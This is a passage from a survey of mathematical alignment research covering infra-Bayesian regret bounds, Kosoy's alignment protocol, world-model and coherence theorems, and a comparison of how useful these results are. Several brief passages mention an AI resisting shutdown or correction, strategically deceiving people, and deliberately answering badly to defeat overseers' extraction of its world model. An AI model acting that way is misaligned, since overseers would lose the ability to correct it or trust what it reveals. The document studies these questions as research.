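The method rules out the policy that waits for 0, 1, 0, 1. We add the hypothesis that any observations may occur, which is true in every world. Under this hypothesis X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, so an agent with low regret can choose Y only rarely, whatever it observes.

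The same researcher found a weakness in this guarantee. Suppose good weather is worth 1 to the agent, bad weather is worth 0, and touching a hot stove subtracts 0.1. If the agent's hypothesis allows any weather, its worst-case value is 0. If the weather turns out to be good every day, an agent that touches the stove daily still earns 0.9 and so has no regret. The guarantee therefore allows an agent to keep burning itself, even after it has learned that the stove is hot, as long as something else goes better than the worst case. The researcher concluded that the guarantees proved for infra-Bayesian agents were fairly weak, though the theory might be a step towards better ones.

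Kosoy replied that the natural algorithms with low regret would not touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She also suggested, tentatively, that an agent with a rich enough list can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to keep experimenting occasionally. Appel and Kosoy's definitions provide a further answer, because they require the agent to have low regret against every true hypothesis on its list. If the list also includes the true hypothesis that the weather is always good, the agent has to earn nearly 1 per day, so it must stop touching the stove. The gap therefore exists, but it closes as the list gets more detailed.

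### Bounds for robust agents

A bandit, in this field, is a problem like the slot machines, where the result of an action depends only on that action. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis, replaced the usual fixed distribution for each action with a fixed but unknown credal set. The problem then becomes a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks a distribution from its set. For hypotheses with a linear structure, Appel and Kosoy quote her bound as

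Õ(Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(W × T))

Here Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the distributions, and R measures how badly scaled the problem is. The number s depends on the angle at which these conditions cut the boundary of the space of all distributions. If the angle is very small, s is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it stays useful when there are far too many to try.

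Appel and Kosoy extended the theory well beyond bandits. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), to hypotheses made of sets. When this coefficient is small, an agent can always choose so that it either loses little reward or learns a lot about which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, a stricter condition than the one given earlier. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine which problems are learnable in this sense, given a good enough method of prediction.

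The new theory improved the bound for linear problems from Z² to Z. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a set. For small processes run over T episodes, the new regret bound grows like √T, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states than the earlier one.

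The prediction method resembles logical induction. It is a market in which each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. The market posts probabilities for what will happen after each action, and a bettor wagers against them when they fall outside its hypothesis's credal set. An extra bettor, the pessimist, profits when the agent gets less reward than the market expected. The market chooses its probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the market kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would profit reliably until it held more than the total wealth. This is impossible, so the market can't contradict a true hypothesis for long.

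For a finite list of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy proved that the market's total inaccuracy, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is with probability 1 − δ at most

ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ)

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ at 0.01, this is about 12, and it doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A logical inductor has no comparable guarantee, because its theorems give no time by which its prices must become sensible. The newer market has a much narrower task, since it predicts observations and doesn't have to price every sentence of arithmetic. When Appel and Kosoy announced the result, they took the connection as a sign that they were on the right path, because both theories had grown out of work on logical uncertainty. They added that a fuller account of logical uncertainty would need agents that can reason about their own reasoning.

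### Bounds that a computer can reach

Appel and Kosoy's bounds do not address computing time. An agent may have enough data to identify the best action but still need an impractically long time to compute it. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described a family of robust bandits for which an efficient algorithm exists. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. The true hypothesis is an unknown set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose any average outcome that satisfies them.

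A simple version of their method works in blocks of n rounds. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the combinations of action and average outcome it has learned to expect. It then repeats the following steps:

1. If some action has no expected outcomes yet, choose that action. Otherwise, choose the action with the best worst case among the expected outcomes.
2. Play it for n rounds and average the results, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
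3. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

Each stretch enlarges the ellipsoid by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only logarithmically in n. Each stretch accounts for at most one block of n rounds with poor results. In the remaining blocks, the agent loses about 1/√n per round because of the noise. Total regret over T rounds is therefore roughly n + T/√n, up to logarithms. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal and gives regret of about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, each block is then 10,000 rounds long. A more careful version reduces regret to Õ(√T), the best possible rate, and still runs in polynomial time.

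Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations of this problem are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for them and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is therefore near the limit of what an efficient learner can do. Kosoy considers efficient learning without realizability crucial for alignment, and she and Pathak call their result "a small step in that direction".

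*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related setting without rewards or probabilities, in which the learner predicts a set of possible labels, such as the characters that can come next in a program. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next character must be another "=", but after "2==" many characters are possible. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the label that then appears and contains only labels that the true hypothesis allows.

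Kosoy proved that the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays below a fixed number, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. The middle case doesn't occur when hypotheses allow only one label per position. Hypotheses that allow several labels can also force many more mistakes. Suppose one special position out of 1,024 always has the label 1 and the rest can have 0 or 1. To find the special position, the learner has to predict "only 1" somewhere, and if a 0 then appears, it has made a mistake and ruled out only one position. If it always predicts "either", it is wrong every time the special position comes up, without finding out. An adversary can force 1,023 mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses that allow one label per position, a learner never needs to make more than 10, because each mistake can eliminate half of them. Kosoy's result assumes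 that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and she leaves the other case for later.

### Predicting sequences, and the question of deep learning

Kosoy has spent much of 2026 on sequence prediction, the task language models perform when they predict the next token. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) set out to find predictors that run efficiently, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and become nearly perfect on rich classes of predictable sequences. Existing methods usually meet only two of these requirements. Solomonoff induction has the guarantees but no computer can run it, whereas deep learning works well in practice but has few rigorous guarantees.

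Her method builds on LZ77, a data compression scheme from the 1970s that splits a text into pieces, each of which is the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm looks up every earlier occurrence of the current piece and takes a vote on what came next. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong, and they lose their vote for the rest of the piece. A sequence of n symbols has fewer than n voters, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ n mistakes per piece, plus one for its first symbol. If the sequence has m pieces, the total is at most

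m × (1 + log₂ n)

The algorithm therefore makes fewer than 630 mistakes on a sequence of a million symbols that compresses into 30 pieces. The Fibonacci word is one such compressible sequence. It starts from 0 and 01, and each new word joins the previous two: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but the algorithm learns to predict it almost perfectly.

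*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduced a more general measure of complexity, which also counts copies made by taking every second or third symbol. The predictor for this measure is time-efficient and makes few mistakes, but Kosoy had no useful bound on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) narrowed the class of sequences again to get a predictor that is fast and needs little memory. Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

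Kosoy wrote the introduction to the first paper and provided its algorithms and proof sketches. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude then wrote most of the remaining sections, including details of the proofs, and she checked them.

These papers touch on the most common criticism of learning theory as a guide to modern AI, that it explains deep networks poorly. Classical learning theory guarantees that a learner restricted to a limited class of functions will do about as well on new data as on its training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned those labels almost perfectly. A class of functions that can fit any labels is too broad for the classical guarantee to apply, yet the same networks do well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels.

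Kosoy concedes that the theory of how deep learning generalises is "in its infancy", but she expects theorists to work it out eventually. Her group is working on what she calls compositional learning theory, which studies how learners can exploit the fact that things in the world consist of simpler parts. She hopes it will either explain why deep learning generalises or lead to rival algorithms that come with guarantees.

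The sequence papers are only an early step towards the second option. In a sequence of a million symbols, the LZ77 bound is informative only if the pieces average more than about 21 symbols, since otherwise the bound exceeds the length of the sequence. Ordinary prose seldom repeats itself in stretches that long, so the bound gives no guarantee for the kind of text that language models predict well. Even if someone found a provably good algorithm for text, it would affect AI safety only if companies used it instead of neural networks or if it helped explain neural networks.

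### The planned route to an alignment protocol

Kosoy's agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and lists what is wrong or missing in it. Two of the problems are limited computing power and a lack of guarantees for individual environments, which includes traps and realizability. The other three concern what an agent cares about and how it sees itself:

- AIXI's goal depends only on its own observations, but people can care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria.
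- AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a short description of its own observations. Scientists look for simple laws of particles and fields, and a description of the colours that reach one person's retina would be horribly complicated by comparison.
- A useful theory should be able to identify which physical systems are agents and what they want. The difficulty is that any behaviour whatsoever is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour.

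Kosoy's proposed protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, would draw on all this. She earlier called it PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Roughly, an AI would work out which agents' actions led to its own existence, identify its user among them, infer the user's goals, and act on those goals. The protocol uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of her theory in which hypotheses describe the universe from no particular agent's point of view.

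The table shows how far the theorems in this section reach along that route.

| What the protocol needs | What the theorems provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with limited computing power | Efficient algorithms for one family of robust bandits and for highly repetitive sequences | Efficient learning in worlds as rich as ours |
| Surviving traps | A regret bound, given an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake | A method that tolerates an imperfect adviser |
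| Coping with an incomplete list of hypotheses | Bounds of about √T for robust bandits and small robust Markov decision processes | Similar bounds for large worlds and for several learners at once |
| Goals about things the agent can't observe | No regret bound | A proof that an agent can learn to pursue them |
| Identifying the user and the user's goals | No regret bound | A proof that the method finds the right person and the right goals |

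Kosoy describes the protocol as hypothesised. Most of the proofs are in the upper rows, which deal with learning in general, while the last two cover the steps that would make an AI act on human values. Even the first row is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent is rewarded only after typing a password of 30 binary digits. Describing this world takes little more than the 30 digits, and nothing the agent does is irreversible, but it will need about half a billion attempts on average. A bound that depends only on how simple the world is to describe is therefore impossible, and theorists have to find some other property that makes real environments learnable.

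Critics often ask Kosoy how a particular subproblem, such as realizability, bears on alignment. She answers that every basic question about intelligent agency matters. She thinks an AI that lacks some aspect of agency probably won't be capable enough to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has that aspect and nobody understands why, she thinks it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target.

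The argument would justify almost any theorem about agents, which makes it less useful for choosing among them. It also assumes that builders can't align a system without fully understanding it, which Dewey and Christiano disputed in reviewing MIRI's work. A regret bound for a mature protocol would be easier to defend, since it could show how much a user loses while the AI is still learning the user's goals. That would answer a practical question, provided the learner in the theorem resembles the AI.

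In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. She wrote that most of the work still lay ahead. She planned to bring in more people, because she thought the agenda had many problems that researchers could work on in parallel.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the funding website Manifund, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher to join her and Appel at CORAL for about a year. Her goals were to find and hire someone suitable, train them, and write new papers with them on the group's main topics. These were compositional learning, agents that reason about their own reasoning (which she hopes will also help with traps), and situations with several agents. She named a failed research direction as one possible outcome, but did not name a theorem whose proof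 would count as success. Donors would have had to judge from the papers whether the programme was getting closer to an alignment protocol.

The appeal on Manifund raised nothing. This is weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics, because CORAL had other supporters and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI and several charitable funds. The acknowledgements in Kosoy's March 2026 paper also include the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had been very doubtful about MIRI's theorems ten years earlier.

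## What any capable agent must be like: world-model and coherence theorems

Kosoy's theorems are about particular algorithms. Other theorems show what an agent must be like, given what it achieves, whatever its design. In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, called for more of these under the name "selection theorems". They would show what structure an agent must have if training, evolution or competition selects it for doing well across a broad class of environments.

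In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than its title. It shows that, under some strong assumptions, a best controller can respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state fits that description without modelling anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two theorems that come much closer to the title's claim.

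### Coping with change requires knowing causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep doing well after its environment changes. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect its surroundings. Someone may alter any variable in the environment, for instance by fixing its value in some share of cases, and the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all such problems, if an agent chooses optimally after every possible change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the full causal model. The model covers every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including the causal links and their probabilities.

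The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose an agent bets on whether an unseen patient has a fever, and that 80% of patients do. We then give a share q of the patients a drug that always removes fever. The agent should keep betting on fever as long as (1 − q) × 0.8 is above one half, so it switches when q reaches 37.5%. An observer who sees only the bets can recover the original fever rate as 1/(2(1 − q)). Now suppose we cure all the patients of a certain infection and repeat the test. If the agent switches at about 17%, the fever rate without the infection is about 60%, which shows the observer that the infection causes some of the fevers.

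If the agent is slightly suboptimal, with small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to that regret, though the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to do nearly as well as possible after any of these changes, for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. An agent that learned the model while pursuing one objective could therefore use it for a different one.

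The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions alter their surroundings, which rules out chess and robotics. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this second restriction.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that affect their world, which is an MDP without rewards. The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either an ordered list of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such lists. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest list.

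The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ plays the role that regret played in the last section. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about the agent's training or design, or about whether its preferences are rational.

Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to find that rate. We have the robot press either a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

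| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

A robot that always chooses the better button switches to red at k = 7. Richens and colleagues' estimate is then (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Nobody has to count openings, because the estimate can be read from the robot's first move.

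A less competent robot blurs the estimate. If δ is 0.5, it may press the wrong button whenever the worse option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is the case at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the robot may switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. Longer goals reduce the error. If P is the true probability, then

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

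Each push uses two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. For the robot with δ at 0.5, the bound is about 0.065 with 100 pushes and 0.0065 with 10,000. So an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one must still encode an accurate model, provided it can maintain that ratio on very long goals.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the next step can act optimally without knowing any transition probability. For example, if every action has the same chance of producing an outcome, every choice is optimal, so that chance can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

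### What the experiments tested

The experiments tested the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents were trained for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. A simplified version of the procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The table gives the average error.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
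|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when an agent did well on average. Beyond a depth of about 50, longer goals barely helped. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited experience, because with 10,000 steps an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

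However, each of these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure, which used only the agents' choices, can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't show that a neural network trained without an explicit model would contain one, which is the case where the theorem is most interesting.

### Where the model is, and what it leaves out

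Richens and colleagues prove that the agent contains a world model in the sense that its policy encodes one, so anyone who can query the policy can calculate the transition probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table, similar to Block's Blockhead, that listed the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though nothing in it would look like a model of the world.

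Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, can give much better evidence than the theorem about where a world model is and whether the network uses it. In one study that Richens and Everitt describe, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. But the study covers a single network, while the theorem covers every agent that is competent enough.

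The theorem also doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals. A well-meaning robot and a malicious one could give identical answers about the door. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a model from a highly capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe, even in fields that people don't understand well enough to model themselves. The guarantee gets stronger as agents get better at long tasks, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned, because that would violate the competence assumption. The method also estimates one transition at a time. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, and a realistic one has far too many to list.

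### Weaker assumptions

Several papers from 2026 relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can only partly see. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons succeeds half the time, whatever the door does. Since no agent can do better than succeed every time, the coin-tosser's δ is at most ½, yet its choices reveal nothing about the world. For agents that choose at random, Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below ½. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

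Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, presents his results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. He assumes only that an agent has low average regret over a set of tasks, and he derives a constraint on its memory. Suppose the robot from the opening section has to bet on which side the exit is at each of the two identical-looking junctions, and the exit is on the left with probability 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. If the robot's memory doesn't tell the junctions apart, it is right half the time on average. If its memory does, it can be right 90% of the time. Low regret therefore rules out a memory that merges the two. This result comes closer to describing the inside of an agent, but it establishes only which situations the memory must keep apart.

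Nayebi's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If the robot only bets at even odds, an observer can learn that it should favour left, but can't tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Varying the odds reveals the probability. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) covers the narrowest case, an optimal policy for just one reward function, and finds that the policy carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, which is very little for determining 2,000 probabilities.

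*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent satisfies the original assumption. It proves that if an agent is suboptimal and deterministic, and considers only its goal and the current state, then for any δ below 1 there is a goal long enough that the agent violates the assumption. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to complete each subgoal is only about 37% as likely to complete a hundred in a row. The 2025 theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but we can't expect such an agent to keep the same δ as goals get longer.

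Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, for example at the login or checkout step on which a whole web task depends. For a transition with a probability of 0.7, tested with a δ of 0.05 and 100 trials, their bound on the error is about 0.017. But their procedure needs the true probability as an input, because it compares that probability with the range that the agent's choices imply. An overseer could therefore use it to test whether an agent understands something the overseer already knows, but not to extract knowledge that people lack.

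### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

The coherence argument is older and concerns an agent's preferences. According to this argument, any agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it maximised expected utility. If this were right, theorems about utility maximisers would apply to every sufficiently capable system, regardless of how it was trained.

The usual argument takes the axioms of expected utility theory one at a time, and transitivity is the easiest case. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better. It starts with an apple, pays a cent for a cherry, another for a banana, and a third for an apple. It has an apple again and three cents less, and a trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that foresees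 the whole sequence could refuse the first trade, so the argument works best against agents that consider each offer separately.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 forum post, Thornley argued that no theorem proves the general claim that an agent violating the axioms of expected utility will lose out. The theorems people cite prove something else. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, then some utility function represents them. Their theorem assumes these axioms, and its conclusion is not about sure losses. Showing that violating an axiom leads to losses takes a separate argument, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

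The person from the shutdown section can't decide between law and music, and a dollar more in salary doesn't settle the matter. She swaps an offer from a law firm at $100,001 for a place in an orchestra, then swaps that for a law job at $100,000. She doesn't consider either new option worse than the one she gives up, but she ends up with an offer she likes less than her first. She can prevent this by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She then refuses the last trade, and her preferences remain incomplete. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on agents that can have such preferences without ending up worse off through a series of trades.

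The rule's drawback is that once she has given up the better law offer, she has to treat the orchestra as if she preferred it to the worse law offer. Her past choices therefore gradually fill the gaps in her preferences. Whether this would eventually make an agent behave like an ordinary utility maximiser probably depends on which choices it faces and how far ahead it plans.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one defender of such theorems thought that Thornley had attacked too narrow a definition. Yudkowsky's looser version is that if an agent isn't "shooting itself in the foot" in some particular sense, we can view it as having some corresponding kind of coherence. Plenty of theorems fit that description. This is a reasonable defence of the term "coherence theorem", but it gives up the claim that one result covers every competent agent. Another critic said that Thornley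 needed a stronger case against completeness itself, and a third wanted a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without complete preferences. Thornley's collaborators have since trained agents without complete preferences, but only on small tasks.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, examines the whole argument. As Harris summarises it, predicting an AI's behaviour this way requires three claims: that the AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales rejects all three. The earlier completeness example counts against the second. The first is doubtful because a system may have a weakness that nobody ever finds worth exploiting, and removing it could take more resources than it saves.

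The third claim fails if we allow any utility function, because every behaviour is then optimal for some goal, the same difficulty that arises in Kosoy's agenda. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used this point to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming a fully predictable world in which only the final state has value. If an agent can reach the same two final states from two starting points, and picks the first state from one starting point and the second from the other, it can't strictly prefer either state. Coherence therefore constrains behaviour here, but only because the modeller has decided in advance what the agent may care about.

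In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah for the more modest position that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directedness. An agent that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to change, even if no theorem shows that it must become a perfect maximiser. The strength of this pressure in language models has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence from *Utility Engineering* and the shutdown tests is mixed.

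## Comparing the cases: tests for whether a theorem advances the goal

No theorem shows that every capable system must maximise expected utility, so each of the results described so far needs its own argument for relevance. The disputes over these theorems keep returning to six questions:

- Fit: do the assumptions hold, even roughly, of trained systems?
- Need: does an argument that some AI system is safe require the conclusion as a premise?
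- Redrawing: does the conclusion survive a different but equally reasonable model of the same situation?
- Numbers: does the theorem give a finite bound, or only a promise about the long run?
- Risk: did it lead to a design or an experiment that could have failed?
- Plans: did anybody do something different because of it?

Computer science has theorems old enough for us to see how such questions turned out.

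### Two precedents

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a network of computers will agree on a value, such as whether a payment went through, if even one of them may crash. The result applies when every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, so the other computers can't tell a slow computer from a crashed one.

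Call a situation open if the computers could still decide either way. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. If every computer starts with the value 0 they must decide on 0, and if every computer starts with 1 they must decide on 1. Suppose that no starting situation is open, so that each one leads to a fixed decision.
2. Change the starting values from 0 to 1, one computer at a time. At some point, changing a single computer's value flips the decision.
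3. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the others can't know its value, so they must decide the same way in both cases. This contradicts step 2, so some starting situation is open.
4. From any open situation, some order of delivering the messages leads to another open one. (This is the hard part.) An unlucky network can therefore put off the decision forever.

The theorem gave designers a short list of assumptions to relax. Michael Ben-Or dropped determinism and let the computers make random choices. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer relaxed the timing by assuming *partial synchrony*. In one version, messages may take any length of time until some unknown moment, after which they arrive within a fixed limit. Their protocols, which can tolerate two crashes among five computers, never let two computers decide on different values, however unreliable the network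 is, and they reach a decision once messages arrive on time. Many large databases still divide their guarantees this way.

The 1985 result does well on most of the six questions because real networks delay messages and real computers crash. It fails on redrawing because a modest change to the timing assumption removes the impossibility. Failing this way can be an advantage for an impossibility theorem, as long as someone works out which change is enough and whether real systems allow it.

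The "no free lunch" theorems are equally famous but have been less useful. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never try the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A related theorem covers learning. Suppose a program has seen a thousand pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" and must label a new one. Exactly half of all possible rules that fit those examples would label the new picture a cat, so on average every learner is right half the time.

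The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem is correct, but the theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost none of them arise in practice. Nearly every possible rule is random noise, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be described in even 100 fewer bits than a full table of its answers. Real pictures have patterns, which is why trained networks label them well. François Chollet, an AI researcher, nevertheless cited the theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

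The power-seeking theorems count reward functions in a way that should worry anyone who relies on them. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems exactly when shuffling the values of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. The orbits in which Turner and colleagues count reward functions have that property. If people drew their goals evenly from an orbit, no method could learn where reward tends to lie, yet reinforcement learning works. However, any pattern that a learner can exploit makes some search methods better than others, whereas the bias towards staying on shrinks gradually as the goals become less evenly weighted.

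### The cases side by side

| Theorem | Fit | Need | Redrawing | Numbers | Risk | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle and tiling | No: trained systems don't act on proofs | Yes: a successor must keep its builder's goals | No: tiny errors in self-knowledge remove the paradox | Partly: safety for a number of steps no agent can name | Little: a theorem prover without a worked example | MIRI's, for several years |
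| Logical induction | No: trained weights don't keep revising beliefs forever | Indirectly: it covers beliefs, not goals | Mostly: it works with other classes of traders | No: it sets no dates | No: it led to more theory | Yes: a review helped to win a larger grant |
| Utility indifference | No: nobody can write a utility function into a network | Yes: an AI must accept shutdown | Partly: another way of reasoning may fix the coin problem, but not the machinery problem | Yes: an exact correction | Yes: the design failed on paper | Yes: later designers tried to avoid its faults |
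| Off-switch game | Partly: it needs an AI that already wants what its user wants | Yes: an AI should let people overrule it | No: an AI that knows more than its user may avoid shutdown | Yes: an error rate above which deferring doesn't pay | Little: mostly new versions of the game | Some: theorists studied where deferring fails |
| Thornley's theorems | Partly: models' choices shift with the wording | Yes: they list what a safe agent must violate | Partly: an agent that dislikes manipulation escapes | Yes: a price for blocking the button | Yes: tests on grid agents and language models | Yes: a new training method |
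| Turner's power-seeking theorems | Partly: retargetability may hold, but optimality doesn't | Partly: they concern survival, not seizing control | No: Dreamland reverses the percentages | Yes: shares of goals, counted equally | Little: informal analysis of one game | Yes: Turner moved away from optimal policies |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Partly: goals fit training but are equally likely | Partly: shutdown in unfamiliar situations | Weakly: more shutdown states lower the share | Yes: at least n/(n + 1) | Not yet: one could count trained agents | None obvious |
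| Kosoy's regret bounds | No: they cover particular algorithms | Later: a bound for the whole protocol would help | Better than most: sets of probabilities cover what the model omits | Yes, with large constants | Little: runnable algorithms, but no safety design | Yes: several funders paid for more |
| World-model theorems | Roughly, for goals of limited length | Partly: they reveal beliefs, not goals | Mostly, with extra conditions | Yes: error shrinks with longer goals | Yes, but the agents had explicit models | Some: follow-up theory |
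| Coherence theorems | Unclear: the evidence on language models is mixed | Yes: they would extend other theorems to every capable system | No: incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses | No: a pressure of unknown size | Indirectly: researchers fitted utilities to models | Yes: critics looked for agents without complete preferences |

The theorems that would be most useful in a safety argument tend to apply least well to trained systems. Tiling theorems concern whether goals survive self-modification, but they assume an agent that states its goal explicitly and reasons about its own future choices. The world-model theorems assume only that an agent succeeds at tasks, which an observer can check from outside, but they don't establish what the agent wants. This is probably because mathematicians can prove little about a system's goals without first saying where those goals are, and nobody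 yet knows how to do that for a neural network.

Thornley's theorems come closest to the 1985 result. They list assumptions, he chose one to drop, and the resulting design was tested in experiments that could have failed. Some did, since part of the first set of language-model results came from the order in which the options were listed. But his work is much less complete. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved that their relaxed version of the problem was solvable, and engineers could measure whether networks met its timing assumption. Thornley's group has so far made models somewhat less willing to give something up to influence shutdown.

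Changes of plan are the easiest evidence to misread, because people make them for many reasons. Open Philanthropy's larger grant to MIRI was partly a response to one expert's praise. Turner's change of mind may be stronger evidence, because he moved on after finding a fault in the idealisation.

### Four jobs for a formal result

A theorem can clarify a concept, guide a design, rule a design out, or give a guarantee. Researchers who disagree about a theorem's value often have different purposes in mind. Yudkowsky's standard of a clear problem statement fits the first purpose, and Kosoy's agenda fits the last.

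Christiano's position falls between them. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He thought it should be possible to avoid this no matter what neural networks learn or how they change with size. His method is to propose an algorithm, look for a plausible story about how it could go wrong, then change the algorithm. Lynch gave similar advice about impossibility proofs. She and her colleagues would work on a proof until they got stuck, then work on an algorithm that would refute the impossibility claim, then return to the proof.

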